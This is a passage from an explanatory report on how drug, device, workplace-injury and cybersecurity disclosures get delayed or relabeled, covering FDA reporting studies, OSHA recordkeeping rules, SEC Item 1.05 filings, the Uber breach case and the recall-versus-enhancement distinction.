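Under the rule, a company forwards the information it has within 15 days, without judging whether the report is right or the drug caused the harm, and sends the results of its investigation afterwards. The researchers acknowledged that a company might reasonably spend longer confirming a death, and Kenneth Getz, a researcher at Tufts University, similarly told BioPharma Dive that speed shouldn't come before accuracy. Because the rule already allows for both, missing information is a weak excuse for sending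 a first report three months late, though it can explain why the report lacks detail.

The study may also understate the problem, because it could measure delay only in reports that the companies themselves had dated and classified as serious. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) notes that a company can escape the 15-day deadline by downgrading an event to less than "serious" or by misstating when it first heard of it. The FDA had sent companies warning letters about both practices. The letters show that the FDA suspected some companies of relabeling events, but not how many reports this affected.

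It is hard to say why drug makers were slower to report deaths and device makers were not. The two studies cover different periods and deadlines, and they compare deaths with different kinds of events. The drug study included only serious events, whereas most of the device reports concerned malfunctions, many of which probably hurt nobody.

### Reports that doctors couldn't see

For almost two decades, the FDA let some device makers keep reports of injuries and malfunctions out of the public database. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the program, called alternative summary reporting, was created because about 15 staff had to read thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed that manufacturers of certain devices instead send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year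 or year. The program started in 2000 with a few devices, which the FDA listed publicly. It grew to cover about 100 devices, and by the time of the investigation the FDA declined to provide a complete list.

In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

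Companies that used the program with permission were not relabeling, because the FDA had changed where they were required to report. A low public count could still help them commercially, even if the regulator had the full figures. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that a sales representative could print out only the public reports when trying to persuade a doctor to switch products.

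The FDA defended the program by saying that it covered well-understood problems and freed staff to look for new ones. The agency's analysts could always see the data, whereas they may miss a death misfiled as a malfunction. But surgeons choosing a stapler could not see the data, and even Robert Califf, who had led the agency, said he had never heard of the program. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reports that shortly after the recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a part of implanted heart defibrillators, the FDA and the company agreed to keep malfunction reports about it out of public view, even though the danger was already public. Those reports eventually numbered 50,000.

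Device makers were supposed to report deaths in the public database, except for those involving certain older heart valves. After the FDA released 5.7 million hidden reports in June 2019, KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths among them. The exception covered about two-thirds, leaving 59 ineligible deaths, of which only eight appeared to have been revised later. The FDA pointed out that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 percent of the reports. Medtronic said one of these deaths, involving an insulin pump, was caused by a stroke and pneumonia. So very few openly reported deaths turned up in the hidden database, even though companies could easily have put them there.

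The end of the exemptions shows how much a public count can depend on the reporting channel. The FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018.

Events are still awkward to count because one public report can cover many of them. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report with a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries attached. Another exemption, for patient registry data, let a company report as many as 347 deaths in a single filing. The program that replaced alternative summary reporting lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device combine malfunctions in one public report. The database now has a field for the number of events in each report, but anyone who counts only the reports will miss most of the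 events.

### Intent, missing information and poor forms

Poorly designed forms are part of the problem. Everhart and colleagues found that many reports didn't state when the manufacturer learned of the event, and recommended that the FDA require that date. A company can easily leave the date blank when it is optional, but could hardly falsify it by accident if it were required.

The form can't fully explain late reporting, because every manufacturer uses the same one and most reports with usable dates arrived on time. Late reports were concentrated in three companies, which suggests that something about those companies mattered, perhaps their record-keeping, their products or their willingness to wait. But these companies are large and file many reports, so their share of the late ones exaggerates how unusual they are. Everhart and colleagues could not determine the companies' motives, and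 they note that late reporting breaks the rule whatever the reason.

Cyberonics, which made nerve stimulators for epilepsy, provides the best evidence that a company could have used the label correctly all along. In 2016, Kinard examined its reports, and CNBC ran a story about deaths reported under other categories. Afterwards, she says, the company began checking the "death" box when it applied. This didn't require a change to the form or the rule. Cyberonics may have been careless until journalists were watching. Uncertainty about what had killed its patients is a less convincing explanation, since publicity wouldn't have resolved it. Kinard saw no similar improvement at other manufacturers.

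Some drug cases offer firmer proof of concealment. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib. *Why are there deadly drugs?* also refers to documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. Some companies therefore hid harm deliberately, but prosecutors pick the worst conduct they can prove, so these cases are a poor guide to the typical late or misfiled report.

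Weak enforcement makes both carelessness and concealment less risky for companies. Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published the drug study, observed that no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the 15-day deadline. The problem has continued. A new study described in Kenner (2026), *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information, leaving at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

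Everhart and colleagues suggest that the FDA or an outside group regularly publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports, so that companies file promptly to avoid bad press. The Cyberonics case gives some reason to think this would work. But Becton Dickinson would have topped such a list for events it says it found by searching its old records. Other companies might conclude that it is safer not to search.

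## How do employers keep injuries out of the official count?

Unlike a device maker categorizing a death that has already happened, an American employer can sometimes change an injury's category by changing the treatment, because the recording rule depends partly on the care the worker receives.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires employers with more than ten workers in most industries to keep a log of "recordable" injuries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria* (2019), a work-related injury is recordable if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. A few diagnoses, such as a broken bone, always count, but an injury that needs only first aid stays off the log.

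### One cut hand

Suppose a worker slices her palm on a sheet of metal and is back at work the next morning. Whether her employer must log the cut depends on what happens in between:

| What happens to the cut | Recordable? |
|---|---|
| A nurse covers it with gauze or a liquid bandage | No |
| A nurse closes it with Steri-Strips (adhesive strips) | No |
| A nurse closes it with ZipStitch, a device sold over the counter | Yes |
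| A doctor closes it with stitches, staples or glue | Yes |
| A doctor recommends stitches and the worker refuses them | Yes |
| A doctor gives a tetanus shot | No |
| A doctor prescribes antibiotics as a precaution | Yes |
| A doctor rules out lifting for two days, and she normally lifts things every week | Yes |

Some of these answers come from OSHA's replies to employers. OSHA (2002) classed liquid bandage as first aid because it covers a wound and doesn't close it. Using ZipStitch takes no special training, but OSHA (2019) classed it as medical treatment because the official list of first aid treatments is complete and the agency can add to it only through formal rulemaking. An index of OSHA rulings covers the glue and the antibiotics.

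OSHA uses treatment as a rough measure of severity. It reasoned in 2001 that stitches require medical training and that people use them for more serious wounds. This works as long as the wound determines the treatment, but a supervisor who is worried about the log can ask for adhesive strips on a cut that needs stitches. If nobody recommends more than first aid, the rule allows the employer to leave the cut off the log, so this isn't relabeling in the strict sense. However, the supervisor's worry about the label has left the worker with a badly closed wound.

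When two doctors disagree about whether a worker needs time off or lighter duties, the rule also lets the employer decide which recommendation is more authoritative and record the case on that basis.

### Pressure on the people who treat injuries

For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which evaluates federal programs for Congress, surveyed a random sample of 1,131 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialized in occupational health. Of the 504 who replied, more than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury off the injury log but was not enough to treat it properly. One respondent described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until one certified that the injury needed only first aid.

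The figure of more than a third covers only requests for inadequate care, because GAO asked separately about adequate substitutes, such as over-the-counter painkillers in place of prescription ones. Requests about time off were more common. Of the 461 practitioners who answered that question, 295 had received at least one request in 2008 to send someone back to work so the employer could avoid recording lost days.

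The survey measured how many practitioners faced this pressure but not how many injuries went unrecorded because of it. Practitioners were counted even if they received only one request during the year, and most respondents treated more than 100 workers a year. GAO also did not establish how often practitioners gave in, although 44 percent thought the pressure affected the accuracy of employers' records at least slightly.

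Fifty-three percent of practitioners had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47 percent had felt it from workers.

### How bonuses and bids attach a cost to the label

The label "recordable" becomes costly because employers and their customers tie money to it. The word itself carries little shame, and few people outside a company read its injury log.

Half of the practitioners knew of programs at their patients' worksites that rewarded workers for having few recordable injuries. A worker who reports a cut may lose the prize for her whole team, so her coworkers have a reason to want it kept quiet. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61 percent knew of such a program, compared with 41 percent of those who had not. Most thought the programs encouraged safer work, and most also thought workers sometimes hid injuries because of them, both of which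 lower the count.

Injury rates can also affect a company's chances of winning contracts, particularly in construction. If a client rejects any bidder with more than three recordable injuries a year per 100 workers, a roofing firm with 50 full-time workers would qualify with one injury, a rate of 2, but a second would raise its rate to 4 and disqualify it. A crushed foot and a palm with three stitches would count equally, but the milder injury is easier to hide, as in the worked model.

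This differs somewhat from the stigma of a word like "release", because the client would presumably apply the same limit if OSHA renamed recordable injuries "category B cases". The firm still loses the contract because of the category, though.

### What record keepers in Washington State did

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of work injuries nationwide from an annual survey based on employers' logs. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, matched Washington State employers' answers for 2008 with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. They then analyzed interviews with record keepers at 110 workplaces, 42 of which had missed at least one eligible claim when reporting to the survey.

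Ninety percent of the workplaces did not comply with at least one of four recordkeeping requirements. Only about half of those that kept a log used OSHA's definition of a recordable case. Others logged cases that led to a compensation claim or a visit to a doctor. The rule requires workplaces to log injuries to temporary workers they supervise, but only 19 of the 53 that supervised such workers said they would.

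Misunderstanding was very common, but about equally so at workplaces that had missed claims and those that had not. The two groups differed more clearly in how they used injury data. Among workplaces with missing claims, 33 percent used the data to judge the performance of supervisors or record keepers, compared with 13 percent of those with complete reports. One would expect this incentive to matter most, because it affects the people who decide what goes on the log.

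Wuellner and Bonauto found no significant link between missing claims and the use of injury data in contract bids or safety awards. The result for awards doesn't show much, because a worker who keeps quiet to protect the team's prize may not file a compensation claim either, which would leave the injury out of both sets of records. The result for bids is stronger evidence against the view that contracts lead employers to hide injuries, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 110.

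The link with performance reviews is also uncertain. Workplaces with missing claims were more likely to run several shifts (71 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because record keepers don't always hear about injuries that happen after they go home. The sample was too small to separate the influence of shift work from that of performance reviews, and fewer than half of the workplaces the researchers contacted took part. Most of the workplaces that under-reported had missed only one claim. The comparison covered only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, so it did not test the boundary between first aid and medical treatment.

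### How far the official count falls short

Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, cite studies in which the BLS survey missed 20 to 70 percent of cases when compared with workers' compensation records. Those records miss injuries too, so they don't give the true total.

BLS says the range is wide partly because researchers used different data and methods, and that its own research reached no definitive figure. Some of the gap would exist even if employers hid nothing. Employers answer the survey within months of the end of the year, but a worker may file a claim later, and a case can qualify for compensation without being recordable. A conference abstract, *BLS Research Into Completeness of Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, lists several possible contributors but no prominent single cause. The undercount is therefore good evidence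 that the official number is too low, but weak evidence of why.

The trend is also hard to interpret. GAO's 2009 report shows that the recorded rate fell from 8.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 4.2 in 2007. OSHA officials credited safer workplaces and the loss of manufacturing jobs. Between 2002 and 2007, however, the recorded rate fell by about a fifth while the rate of deaths at work stayed roughly constant. Employers can dispute whether to record a cut much more easily than a death, so some of the fall may reflect changes in recording. But deaths and minor injuries often have different causes, so the two rates need not move together.

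OSHA's audits of about 250 worksites a year found that employers recorded more than 90 percent of cases accurately. But the inspectors relied mainly on documents the employers supplied, and interviewed workers in only about half of the audits. They usually arrived about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten the details. Even a prompt audit might not catch a supervisor who had asked for strips instead of stitches, because the log and the clinic's notes would match.

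### Injuries too serious to call first aid

Employers must also report the worst injuries directly to OSHA. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), they have 8 hours to report a death and 24 hours to report an inpatient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Before 2015, employers had to report hospitalizations only when an incident hospitalized at least three workers.

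Michigan hospitals separately report work-related admissions to the state, which allows an unusual check on employers' compliance. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, combined the hospital and employer reports and identified 2,887 workers whose hospitalizations between 2016 and 2018 met the criteria for employer reporting. Employers had failed to report 1,627 of them, or 56.4 percent.

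Employers may have left out an even larger share, because some workers were probably missing from both sets of reports. Employers had reported only 611 of the 2,238 workers whom hospitals reported, or 27 percent. If employers reported the same share of the workers whom hospitals missed, then the 1,260 workers they reported were 27 percent of about 4,600, and they left out nearly three-quarters. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two sets of reports were independent and that the researchers matched every worker who appeared in both.

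Ignorance of the rule might explain these omissions. A dispute over what counts as first aid can't, because an overnight hospital stay is clearly more than first aid. Companies with at least 250 employees reported 68.4 percent of their hospitalizations, while those with ten or fewer reported 32.9 percent. If fear for a company's public image were the main cause, one might expect the large, well-known companies to do worse. Employers also submitted 257 reports that did not meet the rule's criteria, including reports of heart attacks and emergency room visits without an overnight stay. Reilly and colleagues suggest that some employers may have thought a compensation claim or an entry in their own log was enough.

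But employers who knew the rule had a reason to ignore it, because reporting went with a higher chance of inspection. Michigan's safety agency inspected workplaces in 335 of the 1,260 cases that employers reported (27 percent), but in only 130 of the 1,627 cases they did not report (8 percent). The second figure would probably have been lower without the hospital records. Kaplow and Shavell's model relies on the opposite effect, that reporting spares a violator from inspection. The comparison is imperfect because the agency chose cases that seemed to involve a correctable hazard, and the reported injuries tended to involve longer hospital stays.

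The agency could not stop inspecting employers who reported, because in 246 of the 465 inspections, or 53 percent, the hazard that had put someone in the hospital was still there.

### Publishing the numbers

OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) required workplaces with at least 250 employees to submit their injury logs, incident reports and yearly summaries electronically. Workplaces with 20 to 249 employees had to submit only the summary, and only if they were in certain industries. OSHA planned to post each workplace's records online, and expected this to help prevent injuries and encourage accurate records.

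Many participants at a public meeting on the proposal warned that it could encourage employers to underreport. OSHA responded by requiring employers to tell workers that they could report injuries without retaliation, and by prohibiting procedures that discouraged reporting. These measures protect workers who report injuries, but do less to stop a manager from asking a clinic for a different treatment.

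The duty to submit logs and incident reports never took effect. OSHA removed it in January 2019, citing workers' privacy, and said that injury records should generally remain confidential. Employers still had to submit yearly summaries. A 2023 rule restored much of the original plan, requiring workplaces with at least 100 employees in designated high-hazard industries to submit information from their logs and incident reports starting in 2024. OSHA again planned to publish data without identifying workers.

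Many employers did not file even the summaries. GAO estimated in its 2021 report that employers filed them for 35 percent of the workplaces that met the criteria for 2016 and 46 percent for 2018. OSHA officials thought some employers didn't know about the requirement and others didn't want to submit their data. GAO noted that employers may have an incentive not to file, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. OSHA identified almost 239,000 employers that might have failed to file, but put only 750 of them on its list for possible inspection in fiscal year 2019.

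A 2012 court decision also made it harder to penalize employers for poor recordkeeping. OSHA had cited employers up to about five and a half years after they failed to record an injury, but the court limited this to six months. The number of inspections that led to at least one recordkeeping citation fell from about 2,560 in fiscal year 2010 to 971 in 2014.

No study seems to isolate the effect of publication on what employers record. The share of workplaces with a summary on file rose both while OSHA planned to publish the data and just after it dropped the plan, but those summaries could still leave injuries out. A fall in recorded injuries after publication could also mean that workplaces had become safer. Researchers could learn more by matching the same employers' logs with compensation claims before and after 2024, although this would still miss injuries that workers never reported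 to anyone.

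## What do companies do when a cyberattack must be disclosed?

A cyberattack often leaves no record outside the company, so researchers can't check the company's account the way they can check an employer's injury log against hospital records. The company and the hackers may be the only ones who know about the attack, and American law gives the company considerable discretion over what to call it.

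### Two duties with different triggers

All fifty U.S. states require organizations to notify people when someone has taken certain personal data about them, such as Social Security or driver's license numbers. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003. Many of these laws cover only unencrypted data, and many excuse an organization from giving notice if it concludes that the theft is unlikely to harm anyone.

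Listed companies also have a duty to their investors. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that added Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. A company that files under Item 1.05 must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the business. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Item 8.01, "Other Events", covers news that a company chooses to share.

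A cyberattack can trigger a duty to inform investors without a duty to notify individuals, or the reverse. If hackers shut down a steelmaker's furnaces for a month but take no personal data, the company has a lot to report to investors but no data theft to report to individuals. If they copy 5,000 customer records from a large bank, the bank will probably send letters to the customers, but the theft may be too small to matter to shareholders.

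A company has four business days to file under Item 1.05 after it decides that an incident is material. If a retailer finds hackers in its network on Monday the 2nd and decides that day that the attack is material, it must file by Friday the 6th. If its lawyers and engineers take two weeks to reach the same decision, the deadline moves to Friday the 20th. If they decide that the attack isn't material, there is no deadline. The rule requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but outsiders can rarely tell when a company knew enough to decide. By contrast, a 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours from discovery to report confidentially to the government, as the SEC (2023) noted when it adopted the rule.

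The companies that used Item 1.05 in its first year filed fairly quickly. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of that year by the law firm Debevoise, found that 26 companies filed under the heading, a median of 4.5 business days after detecting the incident. The average was 7.88 days, and nearly half filed within four. But these figures leave out companies that were still deciding whether their incident was material, or had decided it wasn't.

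### Uber's bug bounty

Uber's relabeling of a 2016 attack is unusually well documented because it led to a criminal trial. Most of the facts below come from the federal appeals court ruling in the case, *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that anyone could read online and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, began to investigate Uber's data security. The following year Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

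In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's systems by much the same route and took the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan and a group of Uber staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program, which rewarded outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as vulnerability research.

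Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the attack. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the company's data was encrypted, although the attack had just shown that some of it wasn't. When Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the fall of 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

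In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot make a hack lawful by approving it afterwards. It upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, which scheduled the petition for its conference of June 25, 2026, according to the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

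The case is good evidence that companies relabel incidents, but only weak evidence that they do so because of the stigma attached to a label. Sullivan's team worried that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the FTC about encryption. A second theft by the same method, soon after sworn testimony on the subject, would have embarrassed Uber whatever the company called it.

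The conviction may also deter less than it seems to, because the obstruction charge depended on the FTC already having an open investigation. A company not under investigation by any agency could disguise a breach in the same way without risking that charge, although its managers could still be charged with misprision.

### The attacks that companies hid

Few cover-ups end in a trial, so researchers have used share prices to estimate how much companies hide. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne published one such study in 2018 and summarized it in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They collected attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015 and separated those the companies disclosed promptly from those they withheld until someone else, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed them.

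When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.3 percent over three days and 0.72 percent over a month. When outsiders discovered an attack the company had withheld, the shares fell by 1.5 percent over three days and 3.56 percent over a month.

Amir and colleagues also compared the withheld and disclosed attacks using the companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. The withheld attacks were worse by both measures. A company that had disclosed one of them might have seen its shares fall nearly as far, so the difference of almost 3 percent doesn't show that honesty saves a company that much of its value.

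Hiding a bad attack can cost a company less than disclosing it. If disclosure would cost 3 percent of the company's value, and hiding the attack carries a one-in-five chance that outsiders discover it and the shares fall by 4 percent, hiding it costs 0.8 percent on average. This comparison is Kaplow and Shavell's condition for confessing, applied to investors instead of inspectors.

Amir and colleagues infer that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. The reasoning builds on Dye's model, in which investors can't tell uninformed companies from secretive ones. Let q be the chance of a hidden attack, in investors' minds, when a company has said nothing. Since hidden attacks cost 3.56 percent on average, the silent company's shares already trade at a discount of

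q × 3.56 percent

If the company has suffered an attack that will cost less than this discount, disclosing it raises the share price, because the news is better than investors feared. The company hides anything worse. Now assume that the costs of attacks run evenly from zero up to some maximum. The disclosed attacks then lie between zero and the cutoff, and their average is half the cutoff. That average was 0.72 percent, so the cutoff is 1.44 percent, and

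q × 3.56 = 1.44, which gives q = 0.40

The 40 percent estimate for q depends on the assumptions. If costs aren't evenly distributed, the cutoff could be lower, but it can't be below 0.72, the average cost of the attacks beneath it, so q must be at least 20 percent. It could also be higher than 40 percent, because part of the 3.56 percent fall is probably a punishment for the company's silence. If the attack itself accounted for only 2.5 points of the fall, q would be about 58 percent.

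Investors rarely have reason to be that suspicious of a particular company. If the model is roughly right, companies usually don't disclose serious attacks unless some information has already leaked.

A harder problem is that the study includes only the hidden attacks that outsiders eventually found. Large thefts are probably easier to find than small ones, because more customers notice fraud and hackers have more reason to boast. If so, the hidden attacks in the study would look worse than average by any measure of severity, even if companies hid large and small attacks equally often.

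The pattern also seems to contradict the worked model, in which companies relabel the mildest events because inspectors easily catch the worst. In Dye's model, investors can't catch a company that stays silent, so companies hide whatever would hurt them most. Cyberattacks between 2010 and 2015 were probably closer to this.

The SEC had not yet created the label "material cybersecurity incident", so none of these companies was avoiding it. SEC staff issued guidance in 2011, but no disclosure rule mentioned cyberattacks. Companies that kept quiet most often said that the attack was immaterial. Amir and colleagues think the real reason was probably fear of lawsuits, which followed disclosure almost automatically and are a legal cost separate from label stigma.

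### Announcing on a busy day

Earlier studies found that share prices barely react when companies announce breaches. Amir and colleagues attribute this to companies hiding the worst breaches. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, tested another explanation, that companies announce breaches on days when investors are busy with other news.

Researchers used *The Wall Street Journal* to measure how crowded each day was with business news, which they call news pressure, and compared it with the dates of American breach announcements from 2008 to 2018. A simple correlation between the two would not show that companies chose their dates, because a wave of hacking could both fill the newspaper and produce many announcements.

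Foerderer and Schuetz therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects how busy the news is but has no other connection with breaches. A long-scheduled political event could serve as one. This let them isolate the news pressure that companies could have predicted, since a company can plan only around busy days it sees coming.

Companies announced 4.44 percent more breaches on days when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher. This tendency was stronger for breaches that were severe, had causes inside the company, or exposed health data or login credentials.

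The median announcement reduced a company's market value by an estimated $347 million on a day with average news pressure and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier. The estimated benefit of announcing on the busier day was $262 million.

The shift is surprisingly small for so large a saving. For every 100 breaches companies announce on average days, they announce about 104 on the same number of busier days. Perhaps most companies can't wait, because of state deadlines or because a journalist has already called. Few of them may know about the effect, or the saving may be smaller than estimated. It may also be temporary, if investors catch up with the news a week later.

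The timing could also be harmless, because companies may release all sorts of news in the same predictable weeks, such as when they publish quarterly results. But that wouldn't obviously explain why the effect was stronger for severe breaches and those with internal causes, where companies have more reason to avoid attention.

Under Item 1.05, companies have less time to wait for a busy news day than most of these companies had. A company can still choose when to announce an incident, within limits, by choosing when to decide that it is material.

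### From Item 1.05 to Item 8.01

Under the 2023 rule, companies could disclose a cyberattack on the same public form under either Item 1.05, which has the word "material" in its title, or Item 8.01, which does not. At first, most chose Item 1.05, the more alarming of the two. Between December 18, 2023, when the rule took effect, and May 21, 2024, 17 companies disclosed incidents under Item 1.05, while Debevoise counted six that used Item 8.01.

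Many of the 17 companies didn't have to use Item 1.05. Only two identified a material impact in their first filing. The others said there was none or that they didn't know yet. They may have feared missing the deadline under a new rule, and if so, that fear outweighed any stigma attached to the heading.

On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC division that reviews company filings, published *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*. He encouraged companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to use a different heading, such as Item 8.01, for incidents that were immaterial or that they hadn't yet assessed. He worried that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for material ones. The statement had no legal force, but his staff followed it with 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05.

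In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all of its customers. It filed under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the heading for material cybersecurity incidents, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances or operations. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for more detail and questioned the choice of heading, suggesting that a milder one might be correct even for such a large theft. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

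Between the statement and the end of 2024, nine companies disclosed under Item 1.05 and 28 under Item 8.01. The share of disclosures under Item 1.05, the "material" heading, fell from 74 percent before the statement to 24 percent after it.

These counts alone don't prove stigma, even though companies moved away from the alarming label as soon as they had permission. One can estimate what would have happened if they had simply followed the guidance. Before the statement, 21 companies disclosed incidents without identifying a material impact (15 under Item 1.05 and six under Item 8.01), and two identified a material impact. The second period was about 1.45 times as long, so the same pace would have produced about 30 disclosures that belonged under Item 8.01 and three that belonged under Item 1.05.

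| | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 17 | 6 |
| After it, to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| Expected after it if companies only followed the guidance | 3 | 30 |

Companies therefore used the milder heading slightly less than they would have if they had only been following instructions. The label also became more accurate, because five of the nine later filings under Item 1.05 identified a material impact from the start, compared with two of the earlier 17. The total number of disclosures per month hardly changed, so companies did not respond by disclosing less.

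The numbers are small, and the calculation relies on companies' own judgments about which incidents were material. Stigma could still have influenced those judgments. Hardly any company admitted to harm that met a stricter test, a material impact on both operations and financial condition. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* notes that the first filing to state both was the 26th, in December 2024, from a restaurant company whose online ordering had gone down.

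Proving that a company relabeled an incident requires evidence of what its managers knew when they filed. The SEC had such evidence against Flagstar, a bank attacked in January 2021, before Item 1.05 existed. Flagstar announced the attack under Item 8.01 and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' Social Security numbers and account details. Flagstar corrected the filing about two weeks later. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

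The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify who should decide whether an incident was material, or which factors to consider. Under the current rule, a gap like that could keep the four-day period from starting, even if no one meant to hide anything.

### The rule in late 2026

Companies have continued to use the milder heading, Item 8.01, more often than Item 1.05. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, a 2025 count by another law firm, found 26 companies under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05 since April 2024. By May 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki, the totals since the rule took effect were 50 under Item 8.01 and 29 under Item 1.05, with five companies appearing under both.

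The second pair of totals comes from an update to Debevoise's count. Taken at face value, these totals mean that only three more companies had used Item 1.05 since the end of 2024. Part of that steep drop may come from a change in how the firm counted, so the ratio between the two totals is more reliable than the pace of new filings.

In August 2026, for example, Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 to disclose that an intruder had used deception to get into three employees' computers, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, a data vendor's compilation. An incident of that size may well be immaterial, and many of the 50 companies could say that theirs were too.

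The low totals under both headings are harder to explain without underreporting. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) observed that companies had filed far fewer reports than the growing risk of attacks would suggest. When the SEC adopted the rule, it cited a security company's survey as evidence that companies might be underreporting. But most attacks on a large company may be immaterial to its investors, and nobody has an independent list of material attacks to compare with the filings.

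Item 1.05 was still in force in late 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing it. The agency's November proposal to overhaul disclosure rules concerns executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

The meaning of "material" may change even if the rule doesn't. Gerding had told companies to consider harm to their reputation and customer relationships as well as the effect on their finances. In July 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns. The two views are compatible when a breach drives away customers and reduces revenue. But if stolen data embarrasses a company without affecting its sales, Atkins's view would make it easier for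 the company to justify using Item 8.01 or filing nothing.

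## What happens when a repair must be called a recall?

Some disclosure labels apply to what a company does after it finds a fault. A company may be glad to tell customers that it is repairing products it has already sold, but if the law counts the repair as a "recall", the company must also admit that something was wrong. Makers of medical devices and cars therefore have a reason to describe a repair as an improvement, a service or a software update.

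### Restoring a device or improving it

For an American medical device, a recall implies a violation of the law. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a device already on sale that the agency considers to break the law seriously enough to justify legal action, such as seizure. A correction can be a repair made where the device is used, so a company can recall a device without taking it back. An enhancement is a change that improves a device without remedying a violation.

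One of the FDA's examples is a blood test with a promised sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning it detects a substance in 95 of every 100 samples that contain it. Two years after launch, the company finds that its tests reach only 90 percent. If it modifies the tests in use to bring them back to 95 percent, the FDA would generally consider this a recall. If the test still reaches 95 percent and the company raises its sensitivity to 98 percent, the change is an enhancement.

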